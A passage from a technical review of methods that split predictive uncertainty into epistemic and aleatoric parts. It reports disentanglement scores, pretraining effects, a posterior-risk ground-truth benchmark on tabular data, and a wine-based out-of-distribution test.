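Here r(aleatoric, noise) is the correlation of the aleatoric estimate with lost accuracy in the label-noise experiment, and the other terms follow the same pattern. A perfect method scores 0. A method that reports the same rising score under both names gets (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, which makes a useful benchmark for the results. The table gives averages over two image datasets, a table of wines and a set of brain recordings, for the entropy decomposition and for a variance split on networks that predict a noise level for each logit:

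| Source of the varying predictions | Entropy decomposition | Variance of the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.460 | 0.729 |
| DropConnect, which switches off weights instead of units | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Flipout, which samples weights from a fitted distribution | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.434 | 0.590 |

Every logit-variance score is above 0.5, so these methods do no better than a method that reports its total uncertainty twice. The entropy scores are only somewhat better. de Jong and colleagues call deep ensembles the best current method, although Flipout has a lower average score. Most of the error comes from the orthogonality terms.

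On ImageNet, an ensemble trained from scratch had a UDE of 0.248. Its epistemic estimate followed the amount of data and barely responded to label noise. Its aleatoric estimate followed the noise but also changed with the amount of data. That second correlation was 0.947 when it should have been zero, and it accounted for nearly all of the UDE.

For a Bayesian with the right prior, the aleatoric estimate for a single coin can rise or fall as tosses accumulate, but these changes cancel on average over many coins. A steady change across a whole test set therefore means the estimates are faulty.

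The label-noise test is less well founded, because noise can make the truth harder to learn. The average of n outcomes with noise variance σ² has variance σ²/n, so doubling the noise variance also doubles the true epistemic variance, and an estimator that kept its epistemic variance constant would be wrong. The test is fairer to the entropy decomposition, at least in the simple case of a coin, where the mutual information after n tosses is about 1/(2n) whatever the coin's bias. UDE also averages over a whole dataset, so a method can pass while misjudging individual inputs.

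Pretraining seems to make the separation worse. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks from the same pretrained weights and got a UDE of 0.545 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch. The estimated epistemic uncertainty of the fine-tuned ensemble was very small, as expected for networks that share a starting point.

In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian networks. They replaced between 10% and 50% of training labels at random and divided the percentage change in the epistemic estimate by the percentage change in the aleatoric one. When they trained the whole network on CIFAR-10, the ratio for mutual information was at most 0.04. When they trained only a Bayesian final part on top of a fixed pretrained network, it was between 0.74 and 1.83. They suggest that the strong correlations reported in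 2024 come as much from how the networks were trained as from the formula.

This can explain only some of those correlations. The 2024 ImageNet networks were pretrained, but de Jong and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 networks were not, and the CIFAR-10 estimates were at least as strongly correlated. Toure and Stephens also compared a small network trained throughout with a much larger fixed one, so the two networks differed in architecture as well as training.

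### Posterior risk as a known truth

None of these tests compares an epistemic estimate with the correct value for a particular learner and dataset. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, define such a value and generate data for which they can compute it. Posterior risk is the expected loss of a trained predictor, averaged over all the functions that could have produced the training data, each weighted by its probability. For squared error it is

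noise variance + variance of the plausible functions + (prediction − their mean)²

The first term is aleatoric and the other two are epistemic. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the plausible functions at an input have mean 3 and variance 0.5, and the network predicts 5. By luck, the true function is also 5 there. Three definitions of the epistemic part then give very different answers:

| Definition | Epistemic part |
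|---|---|
| Spread of the plausible functions | 0.5 |
| Squared error against the true function | 0 |
| Posterior risk minus the noise | 0.5 + (5 − 3)² = 4.5 |

The spread does not show whether the prediction is a poor choice given the data. The error against the truth can be small because of a lucky guess. Posterior risk avoids both problems, but it requires a prior over functions.

Wizgall and colleagues know the prior in the benchmark because they chose it. They took the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets, such as measurements of concrete and wine, and discarded the outcomes. For each task they drew a function from a prior, added noise of known variance, and used Bayes' rule with the same prior to find the plausible functions. They used three kinds of prior (Gaussian processes, sums of 200 decision trees and small Bayesian neural networks), four patterns of noise, and two kinds of training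 set, one of which left out the most unusual fifth of the inputs. This makes 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 tasks, each repeated ten times. They confirmed that the 90% intervals contained the true function about 90% of the time.

The test covered 17 methods, each tuned only on how well its total uncertainty fitted held-out outcomes, so that tuning did not favor any particular split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The two methods that led on both were a version of SNGP with a variance head and a Gaussian process method with one hidden function for the mean and another for the noise.

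DEUP and evidential regression did worst. The result for evidential regression is consistent with the theory, since its loss does not determine how uncertainty is split between noise and model uncertainty. DEUP needs a separate noise estimate for each input, but the benchmark has no repeated outcomes from which to get one, so Wizgall and colleagues subtracted the same constant from every predicted error. Subtracting a constant leaves the ranking unchanged, so DEUP in effect ranked inputs by their predicted total error, although the noise varied between inputs in three quarters of the tasks. The result is therefore weak evidence about how DEUP would perform with a good noise estimate.

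Every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of the plausible functions more closely than posterior risk. This supports Jiménez and colleagues' argument that current estimates miss the predictor's own bias. All the estimates agreed only weakly with the squared error against the true function, but this is a harsh test because even a perfect estimate would not show where a prediction is close to the true function by chance.

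The benchmark also shows how strongly the true quantities are related. The noise variance and the spread of the plausible functions had an average rank correlation of 0.42, which makes sense because noisy outcomes carry less information. Subtracting the true correlation from a method's own gives its excess entanglement:

| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Excess over the truth, using the spread | Excess over the truth, using posterior risk |
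|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| SNGP with a variance head | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Evidential decision trees | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

When uncertainty is measured by spread, which most of these methods try to estimate, a deep ensemble's estimates of noise and model uncertainty are slightly less correlated than they should be. This considerably weakens the 2024 conclusion but does not overturn it, because correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet are still far above 0.42, and nobody has computed the true correlation on that dataset in the same way. Low excess entanglement also does not prove accuracy, since the methods with the least of it did not have the most accurate estimates.

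### A test of OOD detection with wine

Wizgall and colleagues used the benchmark to check whether OOD detection identifies the best epistemic estimates. They trained the methods on white wines and used the epistemic part to tell red wines from new white ones. Red wines are chemically quite different, and the Mahalanobis distance alone detected them with an AUROC of 0.98. They then repeated the test with red and white wines matched by their distance from the training data:

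| Method | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, matched wines |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with hidden noise function | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP with a variance head | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Bayesian linear regression | 0.979 | 0.485 |
| Evidential network | 0.482 | 0.569 |

On all wines, the methods ranked in nearly the same order as in the main benchmark. After matching, the two rankings were essentially unrelated. The deep ensemble moved from sixth place to first, and the evidential network from last to fourth. A classifier trained on both colours could still recognise the red wines, reaching 0.954, but they now differed from the white wines in how their measurements combined, not in how unusual they were overall. The two leading methods barely responded to this difference, although they tracked the true epistemic uncertainty among white wines much better than ensembles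 did. Which method looks best at OOD detection can therefore depend on the kind of unfamiliar input, even when the training data are the same.

### Spectral normalisation and the limits of the benchmark

Known true values also make it easier to tell why a method works. Earlier comparisons of spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances, had often changed the architecture too. Wizgall and colleagues retuned eight neural methods with it and, as a control, with a strong penalty on large weights. For the four methods that derive their epistemic part from a single network's features, spectral normalisation raised the correlation with posterior risk by 0.10 to 0.11 and the correlation with the spread by up to 0.26. The penalty produced at most half the gain. Ensembles and dropout did not benefit from spectral normalisation, which is expected if their epistemic part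 comes from disagreement between predictions rather than distances between features.

These tests all involve regression on tables with at most 21 input variables. The results may not carry over to photographs or text, where feature collapse is more severe and nobody knows a realistic prior. Methods did better when the true function came from a prior like their own, although the best and worst methods were the same under all three priors. The neural network prior used only 50 hidden units, which may have favoured smooth functions.

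The main scores are rank correlations, which ignore the size of an estimate. A method whose epistemic variances were all ten times too small would score as well as one whose variances were correct. Size can matter a great deal, as in the earlier example of clinic referrals, but checking it on real data requires repeated labels.
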